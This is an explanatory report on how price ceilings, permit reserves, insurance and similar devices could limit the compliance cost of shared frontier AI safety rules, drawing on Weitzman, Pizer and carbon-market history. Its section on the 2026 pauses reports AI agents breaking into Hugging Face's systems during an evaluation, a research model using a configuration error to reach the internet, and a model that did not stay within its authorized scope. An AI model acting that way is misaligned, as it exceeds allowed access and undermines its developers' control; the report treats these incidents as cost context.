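# Price ceilings, insurance and other limits on the cost of shared AI safety rules

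## What do shared AI safety rules ask of developers, and what can they cost?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model that can do skilled research or programming may also be able to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, so governments and developers have started to write safety rules for such models. A shared safety regime is a set of these rules that several developers or countries accept by law, treaty or voluntary pledge. A developer's compliance cost is whatever it gives up to follow the rules, including money, staff, computing capacity, time and competitive position.

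A developer that signs up to shared AI safety rules cannot know in advance how much they will cost. The nuclear industry, treaty drafters and the designers of pollution markets have faced the same problem, and have limited the cost with price ceilings, insurance, caps on damages and exit clauses. Few AI regimes use these limits so far. Whether they would bring in more developers and countries, and how much safety they would sacrifice, depends first on what the rules require and which part of the cost is hard to predict.

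Shared AI safety rules are so far a mix of overlapping company policies and regional laws, with no worldwide regime yet. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on large developers, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compares them. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Two of the Code's chapters apply to every provider of such models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The EU rules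 took effect on August 2, 2025, with the European Commission to begin enforcing them a year later, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Safety testing and compute commitments

Most of the safety testing in these rules starts with capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Red-teaming goes further by having testers attack the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. Outside assessors do some of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that they can apply their own methods to a model or supply staff and skills that the developer lacks. They can also check whether the developer ran its own tests properly, which the Forum calls confirmation.

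An audit is broader than a test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including models used only internally. They propose four assurance levels. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI; level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. Current practice falls short of even the lower levels. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

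Responding to a test result can cost far more than running the test. Nine of the twelve policies that METR examined contain capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a developer must have new safeguards in place. Eight contain conditions for halting development if a model reaches a threshold before those safeguards are in place.

Compute commitments concern the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. A rule can limit how much compute a developer uses for a given purpose, or it can set a compute floor, a minimum share that must go to a stated use such as safety research. A floor costs the developer whatever the same chips would have earned on other work. There is no general figure for this cost, but a figure from OpenAI gives a sense of the scale. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put the overhead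 of its new safety monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute (compute used to run trained models) being monitored, with large variation between workloads.

### Four kinds of cost

The easiest cost to see is direct spending on salaries, auditors' fees, paperwork, and the compute used for testing and monitoring. The rules can also cause delay, which is the time a model stays unfinished or unreleased because of them.

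Developers can also lose ground to rivals, a separate loss that usually accompanies delay. If every developer stops for a month, each loses a month and nobody falls behind. A developer that stops alone may lose customers and researchers who do not come back when it restarts. A shared regime therefore reduces the ground its members lose to each other, but not what they lose to rivals outside it. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled that commitment back in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes reasoning for the rollback that starts from the case of one developer pausing alone.

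The fourth cost is legal liability, meaning any fines and whatever a developer may have to pay people its models harm. Safety rules can lower liability, because good testing prevents some accidents, but they can also raise it, because testing leaves a written record of dangers the developer knew about. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, so a regulator can enforce each promise in it.

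### What testing and compliance cost

Published figures cover almost only direct spending. For the EU rules, the most detailed estimate that deals with frontier models is an old one, from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The nonprofit estimated the cost of complying with a June 2023 draft of the Act, known as Article 28b, because it was the most demanding text then under negotiation. It assumed that an extra internal team of five people on San Francisco salaries would work for three months on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and that the work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in compute.

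For a 10^24 FLOP model, the estimated costs were about €362,500 for internal evaluation, €101,000 for external evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management, together 1.34% of the investment in the model. At 10^26 FLOP, external evaluation rose to about €410,000 and the total cost to roughly €1.4 million. The total fell to 0.07% of the investment, which grew much faster, to nearly €2 billion.

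The estimate supports fairly well the conclusion that paperwork and evaluators' time are a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. But The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and the text it costed was not the final one. Its internal figure covers only salaries, not the compute used in evaluations, and the estimate leaves out delay.

Most newer figures are not specific to frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and up to €400,000 for some types. Those estimates cover AI systems in general, and a percentage of an ordinary system's budget is a poor guide to the cost for a frontier model. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports the German Federal Statistical Office's figure of about $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year afterwards, but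 that figure is for "high-risk" systems, a separate category in the Act. The Code of Practice gives no price, stating only that assessing and mitigating systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

For a frontier audit, no developer or auditor appears to have published a price at all. The nearest substitutes are loose:

- In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier put thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities at "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". The main reason is that reasoning models do better the more compute a tester spends on running them.
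- AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, wants $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). That comes to about $460,000 per person per year, which is an institute's budget and cannot be read as the price of an audit.

The price of compliance is unknown partly because some of the audits that developers may need do not exist yet. A developer that accepts a rule requiring "state-of-the-art" audits may years later have to undergo a level 3 audit, which nobody can perform today. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks, so what counts as compliance is also likely to change. Cost forecasts do poorly even for narrower laws. An analyst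 at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable" in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*.

### The pauses of 2026

The large surprises have come from delays. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

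Meanwhile, OpenAI faced a second problem. On August 7 it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, which require stronger safeguards under its own policy, even during development. On August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for secure environments. The large run restarted on August 28, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1.

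Later in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and that it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before restarting. The length of such a pause depends on how many flaws the search finds, which nobody can know when it begins.

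Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

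OpenAI has described its losses only as "great cost and delays". Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) guessed that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face break-in alone cost between $4 million and $15 million, several times The Future Society's estimate for a whole model. Idle chips could cost much more. Astra's training run used over 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Pausing 100,000 chips for fourteen days would lose 33.6 million chip-hours, which is $33.6 million for every dollar that a chip-hour is worth. This is an upper bound on a hypothetical, since OpenAI has not said how many chips stood idle and could have moved them to other work.

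The companies chose these stoppages after failures of their own, not because shared rules required them, and some of the repairs would have been necessary under any rules or none. The stoppages still show how long a safety halt can last at a leading developer, and how little warning there can be.

### Why uncertainty deters, and not only the average

Suppose that joining a regime is worth $12 million to a developer, in public trust and in restraint on its rivals, and that compliance costs exactly $10 million. It joins. Now keep the average at $10 million but spread it out: a 90% chance of $2 million and a 10% chance of $82 million, the second being a long pause. If the long pause also hands the lead to a competitor, at a further loss of $100 million, the expected cost becomes

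0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (82 + 100) = 20

and the developer stays out. (The numbers are invented.) The mechanism is that harm grows faster than delay does. A week's pause is a nuisance, while half a year may cost a company its place at the front, and a small chance of the latter can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

Economists call the second mechanism option value. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be $4 million or $16 million, so the average is again $10 million. A developer that joins today expects to gain $2 million. One that waits until someone else has discovered the true cost, and joins only if it is the lower figure, expects to gain half of $8 million, or $4 million. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $2 million. But if every developer waits, nobody discovers the cost. A guarantee that the cost will not exceed $8 million removes the reason to wait, because joining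 then pays in either case. The guarantee also lowers the average cost, so part of its appeal is simply a discount, and someone has to fund that discount or accept less safety.

It is unclear how strongly this affects real AI developers. OpenAI paused in 2026 with no limit on the pause's cost, but it could restart whenever it judged the safeguards sufficient. A member of a binding regime might not have that freedom.

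### Devices that limit the cost

The devices differ in which of the four costs they limit.

- A price ceiling, or safety valve, lets a participant pay a fixed price per unit instead of meeting the rest of its obligation, which limits direct spending and, if the payment buys permission to go ahead, delay.
- A reserve is a limited stock of extra permits that the regulator releases when their price passes a set level, and it holds down direct spending until the stock runs out.
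- A replacement rule requires that ceiling payments go toward obtaining the missing protection elsewhere; it limits none of the four costs and exists to recover the safety that a ceiling gives up.
- A limit on delay sets a deadline for a regulator's or auditor's review, after which the developer may proceed.
- A release clause lets a participant relax or suspend its commitment when a stated condition is met, such as a rival going ahead without safeguards, and so limits position lost to rivals.
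- Insurance exchanges an uncertain loss for a regular premium, and it bears mainly on legal liability.
- A mutual is an insurer that the insured firms own themselves, and it covers the same liability where ordinary insurers will not.
- A backstop is a government's promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers, which limits liability for the very largest accidents.
- A liability cap sets a legal maximum on the damages that a developer can owe.
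- A shared compensation pool collects money from several developers to pay victims, so that one member's liability falls partly on the rest.

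## How does a price ceiling limit the cost of a safety rule?

Economists developed the price ceiling for pollution markets, where a firm needs a permit for every ton it emits. Under a ceiling, the government will sell extra permits at a stated price, so no ton can cost the firm more than that price.

Suppose a safety rule obliges a developer to carry out 100 units of testing on a new model before releasing it. The easy tests come first, so each unit costs more than the last. If testing proves cheap, the q-th unit costs q thousand dollars, which makes the hundredth unit $100,000 and the whole obligation about $5 million. If testing proves dear, the q-th unit costs 3q thousand dollars, the hundredth costs $300,000, and the total is about $15 million. (The numbers are invented, and the totals treat testing as finely divisible.)

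A ceiling of $150,000 a unit changes nothing if testing is cheap, because even the last unit costs less than that. If testing is expensive, the fiftieth unit costs exactly $150,000, so the developer stops there. It spends $3.75 million on testing and pays $7.5 million for the 50 units it skips. The ceiling lowers its total cost from $15 million to $11.25 million, but half the testing is not done.

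The ceiling protects the developer most when costs go far beyond expectations. If the q-th unit cost 10q thousand dollars, full compliance would cost $50 million. With the ceiling, the developer would do 15 units and owe about $13.9 million in total. However expensive testing becomes, the total cannot exceed $15 million, which is 100 units at the ceiling price, but the ceiling does not guarantee any minimum amount of testing.

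This kind of ceiling covers only the cost of running tests. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came from failures it had to repair, and cheaper tests would not have shortened them. To limit the cost of such pauses, a rule would have to let companies pay for permission to go ahead with a known flaw, which is much harder to defend.

### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

Whether the ceiling is a good trade depends on what the missing tests were worth. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) provides the standard way to think about this. A regulator can fix the quantity of some activity, or fix a price per unit and let firms choose how much to do. If it knew the costs exactly, it could reach the same result either way. When it doesn't, fixing the quantity leaves the cost uncertain, and fixing the price leaves the quantity uncertain.

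Weitzman compared the best price with the best quantity for a regulator that must choose before it learns the cost. The advantage of the price is approximately

Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / (2 C″²)

where

- Δ is the expected net benefit (benefit minus cost) under the best price, less the expected net benefit under the best quantity;
- σ² is the variance of marginal cost, a measure of how far the cost of one more unit may lie from the regulator's estimate;
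- C″ is the slope of marginal cost, a positive number that measures how fast each further unit gets more expensive;
- B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, a negative number that measures how fast each further unit becomes less useful.

Weitzman's result is a gain minus a loss. If marginal cost turns out higher than expected by an amount a, a firm facing a fixed price does a/C″ fewer units, skipping those that cost more than the price. That saves a²/(2C″) compared with forcing it to do them all. If marginal cost turns out lower by the same amount, the firm does extra units that cost less than the price, and the gain is the same size. The average gain is σ²/(2C″). But the quantity now varies, which is harmful when marginal benefits diminish, because a shortfall loses more than an equal surplus adds. The average loss is σ²|B″|/(2C″²).

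So a price does better than a quantity when marginal benefit is flatter than marginal cost, and worse when it is steeper. If every unit is worth about the same, the regulator can announce that value as the price and let firms find the right amount. If benefits collapse just below some critical level, the regulator should order that level. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would be efficient in the narrow sense, but too few planes would mean disaster. When marginal cost is nearly flat, a small error in the price produces far too much or far too little of the activity. When it is very steep, firms do almost the same amount under either rule.

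The marginal benefit curve for AI testing could have either shape. If each test looks for a different flaw, skipping one loses only one of many chances to find a flaw, and marginal benefit is fairly flat. If the tests together are supposed to establish whether a model can help build a biological weapon, running only half of them may not answer the question at all. No one appears to have measured B″ for AI testing, and without that measurement the formula cannot be used to choose between a price and a quantity.

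Whether developers' costs move together is easier to observe, and it affects how well a price works. Weitzman extended the formula to several producers, with ρ as the correlation between their marginal costs. With n similar producers, the loss from a varying quantity shrinks to a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of the loss with one producer, because producers with low costs make up for those with high costs. For twelve developers, the fraction is one twelfth if their costs are unrelated, but about 82% if ρ is 0.8. Frontier developers use similar technology and draw on the same small pool of outside testers, so a high correlation seems more likely. A price would then lose most of the advantage it would have in an industry of many dissimilar firms.

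The formula also assumes that errors in estimating cost are unrelated to errors in estimating benefit. This assumption fails if the models that are expensive to test are also the dangerous ones.

### Combining a price with a quantity

Weitzman compared only pure prices with pure quantities because both are simple to announce, and he acknowledged that a regulator might do better with something in between. In *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed combining a quantity rule with a price ceiling and a price floor. When costs are moderate, the quantity rule operates as usual. When costs are high, firms pay the ceiling price and do less than the rule requires. When costs are low, the floor gives firms a reason to do more.

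Combining a quantity rule with a price ceiling should do at least as well as a price or a quantity rule alone, because the combination includes both as special cases, as William Pizer (1997) explains in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*. A ceiling so high that nobody pays it leaves a pure quantity rule. The combination works as a pure price when the obligation is so demanding that firms always pay the ceiling price for some of it. A regulator that can choose any combination can therefore always use whichever pure rule is better.

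This holds only if the numbers are well chosen, as the testing example shows. The table gives the expected net benefit to society, in millions of dollars, if the cheap and expensive cases are equally likely. It doesn't count ceiling payments as a cost, because they transfer money without using up resources. Under the pure price, the developer earns $150,000 for each unit of testing and has no fixed obligation, so it does 150 units in the cheap case and 50 in the expensive one.

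| What the tests are worth | 100 units required | Pure price of $150,000 | 100 units with a $150,000 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 each, however many | 5.0 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| $300,000 each up to 100 units, nothing beyond | 20.0 | 15.0 | 18.1 |

In the first row, the ceiling improves on the plain requirement because in the high-cost case the developer skips tests that cost more than they are worth. In the second row, the same ceiling does harm because the developer can pay $150,000 to skip a test worth $300,000. A ceiling of $300,000 would have done no harm, but the developer would never have used it. The effect on safety depends on whether the ceiling is above or below the value of the last test, and a regulator has to guess that value in advance.

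The first row also shows that a ceiling doesn't necessarily reduce testing overall. If a regulator can set only a quantity and weighs both cases equally, its best choice is to require 75 units, because a higher requirement would be too wasteful when testing is expensive. With a $150,000 ceiling, it can raise the requirement to 150 units. The developer then does 150 units when testing is cheap and 50 when it is expensive, an average of 100. The model doesn't address the political question of whether real regulators would use a ceiling to justify a stricter rule or just add the ceiling to their existing rule.

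Watson and Ridker (1984), in *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty*, point out that results like Weitzman's assume straight-line marginal costs and benefits, and errors that add the same amount to the cost of every unit. They used curved functions and errors that multiply the cost, which they considered more realistic. The example breaks Weitzman's assumption about errors because it triples the cost of every test. In the first row of the table, his formula with an average slope puts the advantage of the best price over the best quantity at $1.4 million, while calculating the two cases directly gives $1.9 million. The formula correctly shows that the price is better, but it understates the advantage by about a quarter.

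### Pizer's estimate for climate policy

Pizer tested these ideas on greenhouse gases in the 1997 working paper and the journal article *Combining price and quantity controls to mitigate global climate change* (2002). He varied the uncertain parameters of an existing model of the world economy and climate across thousands of simulated futures, and searched for the tax, the emission limit and the combination of the two that gave the highest expected net benefit.

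In the working paper, the best limit on emissions was worth $69 billion and the best tax $337 billion. The best combination of a limit and a ceiling price beat the tax by only about $2 billion. The tax did much better than the limit because damage depends on the stock of gases in the atmosphere, which was about 760 billion tons of carbon in 1995, while a year's emissions were around 10 billion. The last ton cut in a given year therefore does almost as much good as the first. For 2010, Pizer put the slope of marginal benefit at −0.0012 and the slope of marginal cost at 5.4.

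The five-to-one ratio applies to greenhouse gases, and we can infer little about AI from it. Climate harm depends on total emissions across years and emitters, whereas a dangerous flaw is in one model, and extensive testing of other models doesn't remove it.

Pizer's results for badly chosen rules are more useful here. He took a limit that was far too strict according to his model, holding emissions at their 1990 level, and added a fixed ceiling price. The expected net benefit changes with the ceiling as follows.

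| Ceiling, dollars per ton of carbon | Expected net benefit, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 10 | 237 |
| 20 | 272 |
| 50 | 146 |
| 100 | −287 |
| No ceiling | −3,359 |

Even the $100 ceiling removes more than nine-tenths of the expected loss, although there was only about a one-in-four chance that anyone would buy permits at that price in 2010. Most of the loss came from a minority of futures in which the strict limit became extremely expensive. If the cost of AI safety rules is also concentrated in a few bad outcomes, a high ceiling that developers rarely use could remove much of the financial risk while leaving the rule intact most of the time. Pizer's figure depends on his assumption that climate damage rises smoothly, and it would be different if the futures where the limit was most expensive were also the ones where climate damage was catastrophic.

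He also argues that a fixed ceiling removes firms' incentive to exaggerate their costs. Governments that face unexpectedly high costs will probably relax a strict limit, and firms know this, so they have a reason to make compliance look expensive, for instance by putting off research or keeping old plants running. Under a fixed ceiling, a firm that exaggerates its costs still has to pay the same price. AI developers have a similar opportunity to exaggerate, because they know far more than any regulator about what testing their models costs. But the argument works only if everyone believes that the ceiling will stay where it is, because a developer that expects to talk the regulator into lowering it still has a reason to exaggerate.

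### Unlimited sale, reserves and floors

Every version of a price ceiling requires a unit that someone can count. Tons of carbon are easier to count than protection from a dangerous model. Weitzman noted a similar problem with open-pit mines, where it is close to impossible to measure the pollution that seeps into the ground but simple to check that the mine has installed a given technology. A price per unit works badly in such cases. If AI regulators counted hours of red-teaming, developers could fill the hours with undemanding tests. A developer might also pay the ceiling price to skip the tests most likely to reveal problems and complete only the uninformative ones.

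If the unit is sound, the regulator must decide how many exemptions to sell. If sales are unlimited, a developer can buy as many as it wants at the ceiling price, so its maximum bill is certain but no amount of testing is guaranteed. Murray, Newell and Pizer, in *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (2009), instead recommend a reserve of perhaps 10–20% of the annual limit on emissions, which the government would auction with the ceiling as the minimum price. If demand exceeds the reserve, the price rises above the ceiling.

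Suppose ten identical developers owe 100 units each, and the regulator holds a reserve of 200 exemptions, 20 for each developer. In the high-cost case, each developer would like to buy 50 exemptions at $150,000 each. With only 20 available, each has to do 80 units itself. The eightieth unit costs $240,000, so the auction price rises to that amount. The table also includes the extreme case from earlier, in which the q-th unit costs 10q thousand dollars.

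| Design | Dear case: units done | Dear case: bill per developer | Extreme case: units done | Extreme case: bill per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 100 | $15.0m | 100 | $50.0m |
| Unlimited sale at $150,000 | 50 | $11.25m | 15 | $13.9m |
| Auctioned reserve of 20 each | 80 | $14.4m | 80 | $48.0m |

The reserve keeps four-fifths of the testing in both cases, but it hardly lowers the bill and doesn't protect developers against extreme costs, which they would most want to insure against. The regulator could instead divide the exemptions equally and charge $150,000 for each. The bill would then fall to $12.6 million in the high-cost case and $35 million in the extreme case, and developers would still complete 80 units of testing.

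Murray and colleagues argue for a reserve on theoretical grounds: the price of an exemption should rise as more are used, because each additional one does more harm. Ideally, the price would match the harm exactly. A testing rule could approximate this in steps, for example by pricing the first ten exemptions at $150,000 each and the next ten at $250,000 each. They also make a political argument. Seventeen environmental groups opposed the safety valve in 1997, but by 2008 leading groups, including some of those seventeen, supported a climate bill with a reserve. Limiting the number of exemptions may win over people who would reject an unlimited ceiling.

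Stockpiling is another reason for a limit. If firms can save permits and expect the rules to tighten, they will buy as many as possible at today's ceiling price, and the stockpile will weaken the stricter rule when it arrives. One American climate bill tried to prevent this by selling the extra permits during only one month a year and making them valid only in the year of sale. Murray and colleagues observe that a firm could still use those permits for its current emissions and save its ordinary ones. AI developers can reasonably expect stricter audits in future, so exemptions from testing would need to apply to one named model and expire with it. The regulator would also have to stop developers from saving up credit for surplus tests, or they could use exemptions now and keep the credit for later.

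A price floor increases testing when testing is cheap. With a floor of $120,000 per unit, the government promises to buy any surplus testing at that price, so the developer does 120 units instead of 100. The extra 20 units cost it $2.2 million and earn it $2.4 million. Average testing across the cheap and expensive cases rises from 75 units, with the ceiling alone, to 85. A floor of $150,000, equal to the ceiling, would turn the rule into a fixed price per unit and bring the average back to 100. The government would pay out $7.5 million in the cheap case and collect $7.5 million in the expensive one, so it would break even on average if the two were equally likely.

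For carbon, such an average is nearly as good as a steady 100, because a ton saved in one year offsets a ton emitted in another. Testing doesn't carry over this way, because the extra 50 units go to a model that was already cheap to test, while the model that was hard to test is still released with half its tests undone.

### Can the payments buy back the missing tests?

A replacement rule would spend the ceiling payments on testing elsewhere. In the high-cost case, $7.5 million is available to replace 50 units of testing. That is enough only if others can supply the units at an average of $150,000 or less. At $225,000 each, the money buys 33 units, and at $300,000 it buys 25.

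The higher prices are likely. The developer stopped at 50 units because the next one would have cost it more than $150,000. If an outside tester had offered to do the work for less than $150,000, the developer could have hired it and kept the difference. To avoid the higher prices, the replacement rule therefore needs a supplier that the developer could not use itself. This might be a government institute with idle staff. It might also be another developer that can test its own model cheaply, if the first developer's costs are high because of something unusual about its system.

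That second route makes up the number of tests but not what the missing tests would have found. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's analysis, finds that fixed quantities can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the regulator sets exchange rates between them based on their expected benefits. Tests on two different models are poor substitutes if each model has its own flaws, but better ones if the tests improve methods that everyone can use.

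The replacement rule fails if a shortage of testers has made testing expensive for every developer. Ten developers would each pay the regulator $7.5 million, and the regulator would offer the total of $75 million to the same few firms that the developers had found too expensive. If the number of qualified testers cannot grow before the models are released, the money raises their fees and produces no additional tests. It could train new testers, but only in time for later models.

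Raising the ceiling does not solve this. If every supplier faces the same high cost schedule, the developer skips only the units that cost more than the ceiling, so its payments fall short of the cost of replacing them. At a ceiling of $240,000, for example, the developer skips the last 20 units and pays $4.8 million, but those units would cost $5.4 million to carry out. The payments cover the full cost of replacement only when the ceiling reaches $300,000, and at that price the developer has no reason to skip any units.

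## What happened when pollution markets capped their prices?

Regulators have tried most of these designs on real polluters. Los Angeles ran a permit market with no working ceiling. New Zealand and a group of north-eastern US states set up limited reserves of permits, California and Australia promised extra permits at a fixed price, and many US states let electricity suppliers pay a fee instead of buying renewable power.

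### Los Angeles, 2000–2001

In 1994 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, started a market called RECLAIM. It gave about 350 factories, refineries and power plants yearly credits for nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and planned to shrink the total every year until 2003. A facility that emitted more than its credits allowed had to buy some from another. South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001) explains that if the average price passed $15,000 a ton, the district's executive officer had to propose changes to its board. That price only triggered a review, and the district did not offer to sell credits at $15,000.

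For six years this hardly mattered. The first allocations were 40–60% above actual emissions, according to EPA's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002). Current-year credits cost $26 a ton in 1994 and only $451 for 1998, so companies put off installing pollution controls. Then, in the summer of 2000, drought in the Northwest cut the supply of hydroelectric power, and old power plants around Los Angeles ran much more than anyone had planned. Power producers had only about 14% of the year's credits but bought 67% of the December-expiring credits that were traded for money. They could pass the cost on to electricity buyers, so they kept bidding. Credits for 2000 sold for an average of $45,609 a ton that year and $59,199 in 2001, according to South Coast AQMD's *Annual RECLAIM Audit Report for 2000 Compliance Year* (2002).

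Even at these prices, total emissions in 2000 exceeded allocations by more than 5%, and 43 facilities broke their individual limits, mostly because they had failed to get enough credits. Pollution controls take time to install, so even a company that ordered them immediately needed credits in the meantime. Several facilities shut down temporarily because selling their credits paid better than production.

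The district then had to improvise, and in May 2001 it temporarily took large power plants out of the general market and let them pay a fee on their excess emissions. The fee program was meant to offset that excess (South Coast AQMD 2002). The district also deducted credits from the plants' future allocations, and it had restored all of them by March 2004 (South Coast AQMD 2004). Prices fell below $6,000 a ton, and total emissions in 2001 exceeded the limit by less than a quarter of one percent (South Coast AQMD 2003). The new rules weren't solely responsible, because some companies had already applied to install controls before the board acted. After January 2001 the district received 107 such applications from 39 facilities, and South Coast AQMD projected that the equipment would cut emissions by more than 2,800 tons a year.

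RECLAIM had a larger failure than the price spike. Emissions fell by 19% between 1994 and 2000, against a projected 65%, and EPA attributes the gap mainly to the excess credits at the start. But the spike shows that a market without a price ceiling can still exceed its emissions limit. After a year of very high prices, the district ended up charging for excess emissions anyway, under rules that no company could have planned for.

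### The north-eastern states' reserve

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a carbon market that now covers power plants in eleven states. A plant needs one permit for each short ton of carbon dioxide it emits, and the states sell most permits at quarterly auctions. If the auction price passes a trigger, the states add permits beyond the cap from a reserve equal to 10% of the yearly permit budget. The trigger was $17.03 in 2025, according to the Vermont Department of Public Service's *2025 Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative Annual Report* (2026), and $18.22 in 2026.

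The states used to release these permits rarely. RTO Insider's *RGGI Price Hits Record High, Jumps 40% over Last Auction* reports that they had done so only twice before they released 3.9 million some years ago. Potomac Economics' *Secondary Market Report* (2025) shows that bidders bought the whole 2025 reserve at that year's first auction, in March. The same thing happened in 2026.

| Auction in 2026 | Reserve permits sold | Price of every permit |
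|---|---|---|
| March | 7.85 million | $24.99 |
| June | none left | $35.00 |
| September | 1.15 million, from Virginia | $37.65 |

In March the reserve increased the permits on sale by 43%, but the price still finished 37% above the trigger, according to RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026). By September the price was more than twice the trigger. Virginia rejoined in July and added its own small reserve to the September auction (RGGI, 2026). That reserve also sold out.

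The states have since found about 3.5 million more permits in unused state accounts for the September auction and another 2.2 million for December, according to *RGGI Isn't Working, Can't Work As Configured, and Won't Work* (Caiazza, 2026). Caiazza is a critic of RGGI and treats the numbers as preliminary. If the September figure is right, this extra supply was three times the size of the official reserve at that auction.

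From 2027 the official reserve will be much larger. According to Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2025), a broker's summary from before Virginia's return, the cap will start at 69.8 million permits and fall by 8.5 million a year to 2033, then by 2.4 million a year to 2037. The summary also lists two reserves of 11.7 million permits each. In 2027 the cap and both reserves would total 93.2 million permits, more than the roughly 87 million tons the region emitted in 2025. By 2037 the cap would be down to 9.2 million, and the reserves, if they stayed the same size, would together hold more than twice that number.

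Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2026) calls it most reasonable to expect the first reserve to sell out every year from 2027 to 2037. If that forecast is right, the first reserve will be part of the regular supply rather than an emergency supply, and power companies will plan for it. The rule could still work, because even if both reserves sell out every year, the total supply in 2037 would be 60% below the 2025 cap, according to RGGI. In effect, the states have set a looser cap and set a price for the last part of it.

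The effect on emissions is harder to establish. The reserve permits sold in March 2026 equal about 9% of the region's 2025 emissions, but plants may use some of them for tons they would otherwise have covered with permits saved from earlier years. The states spend the proceeds on energy efficiency, lower bills and cutting emissions. Courtin, Goodman and Brindle (2026) report in *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*, written for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, that the September auction alone raised over $1 billion. Part of this money cuts emissions, but the part spent on lowering bills does not offset the extra tons.

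### New Zealand's reserve

New Zealand's reserve sold out because the government had set the trigger using outdated figures for emissions and the cost of cutting them. The Ministry for the Environment (2021) warned of this problem in mid-2021 and said the market was likely to hit the trigger in 2022. The market hit it sooner, on September 1, 2021, when an auction cleared at NZ$53.85 and opened the reserve for the first time, according to Carbon News' *NZU price crashes through CCR* (2021).

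For 2022 the government raised the trigger price from NZ$51 to NZ$70 and set the reserve at 7 million units (Ministry for the Environment, *Release of updates to NZ ETS regulations and SGG levy*). The first auction that year offered 4.8 million ordinary units plus the reserve, and buyers took 10.5 million of the 11.8 million at exactly NZ$70 each (Llewellyn, 2022, *Goldilocks carbon auction*). The reserve capped the price for that one auction because it was large enough to meet the demand left at NZ$70 after the ordinary units sold. In June the remaining reserve of about 1.3 million units sold out, and the price rose to NZ$76 (Carbon Pulse, 2022, *NZ Market*).

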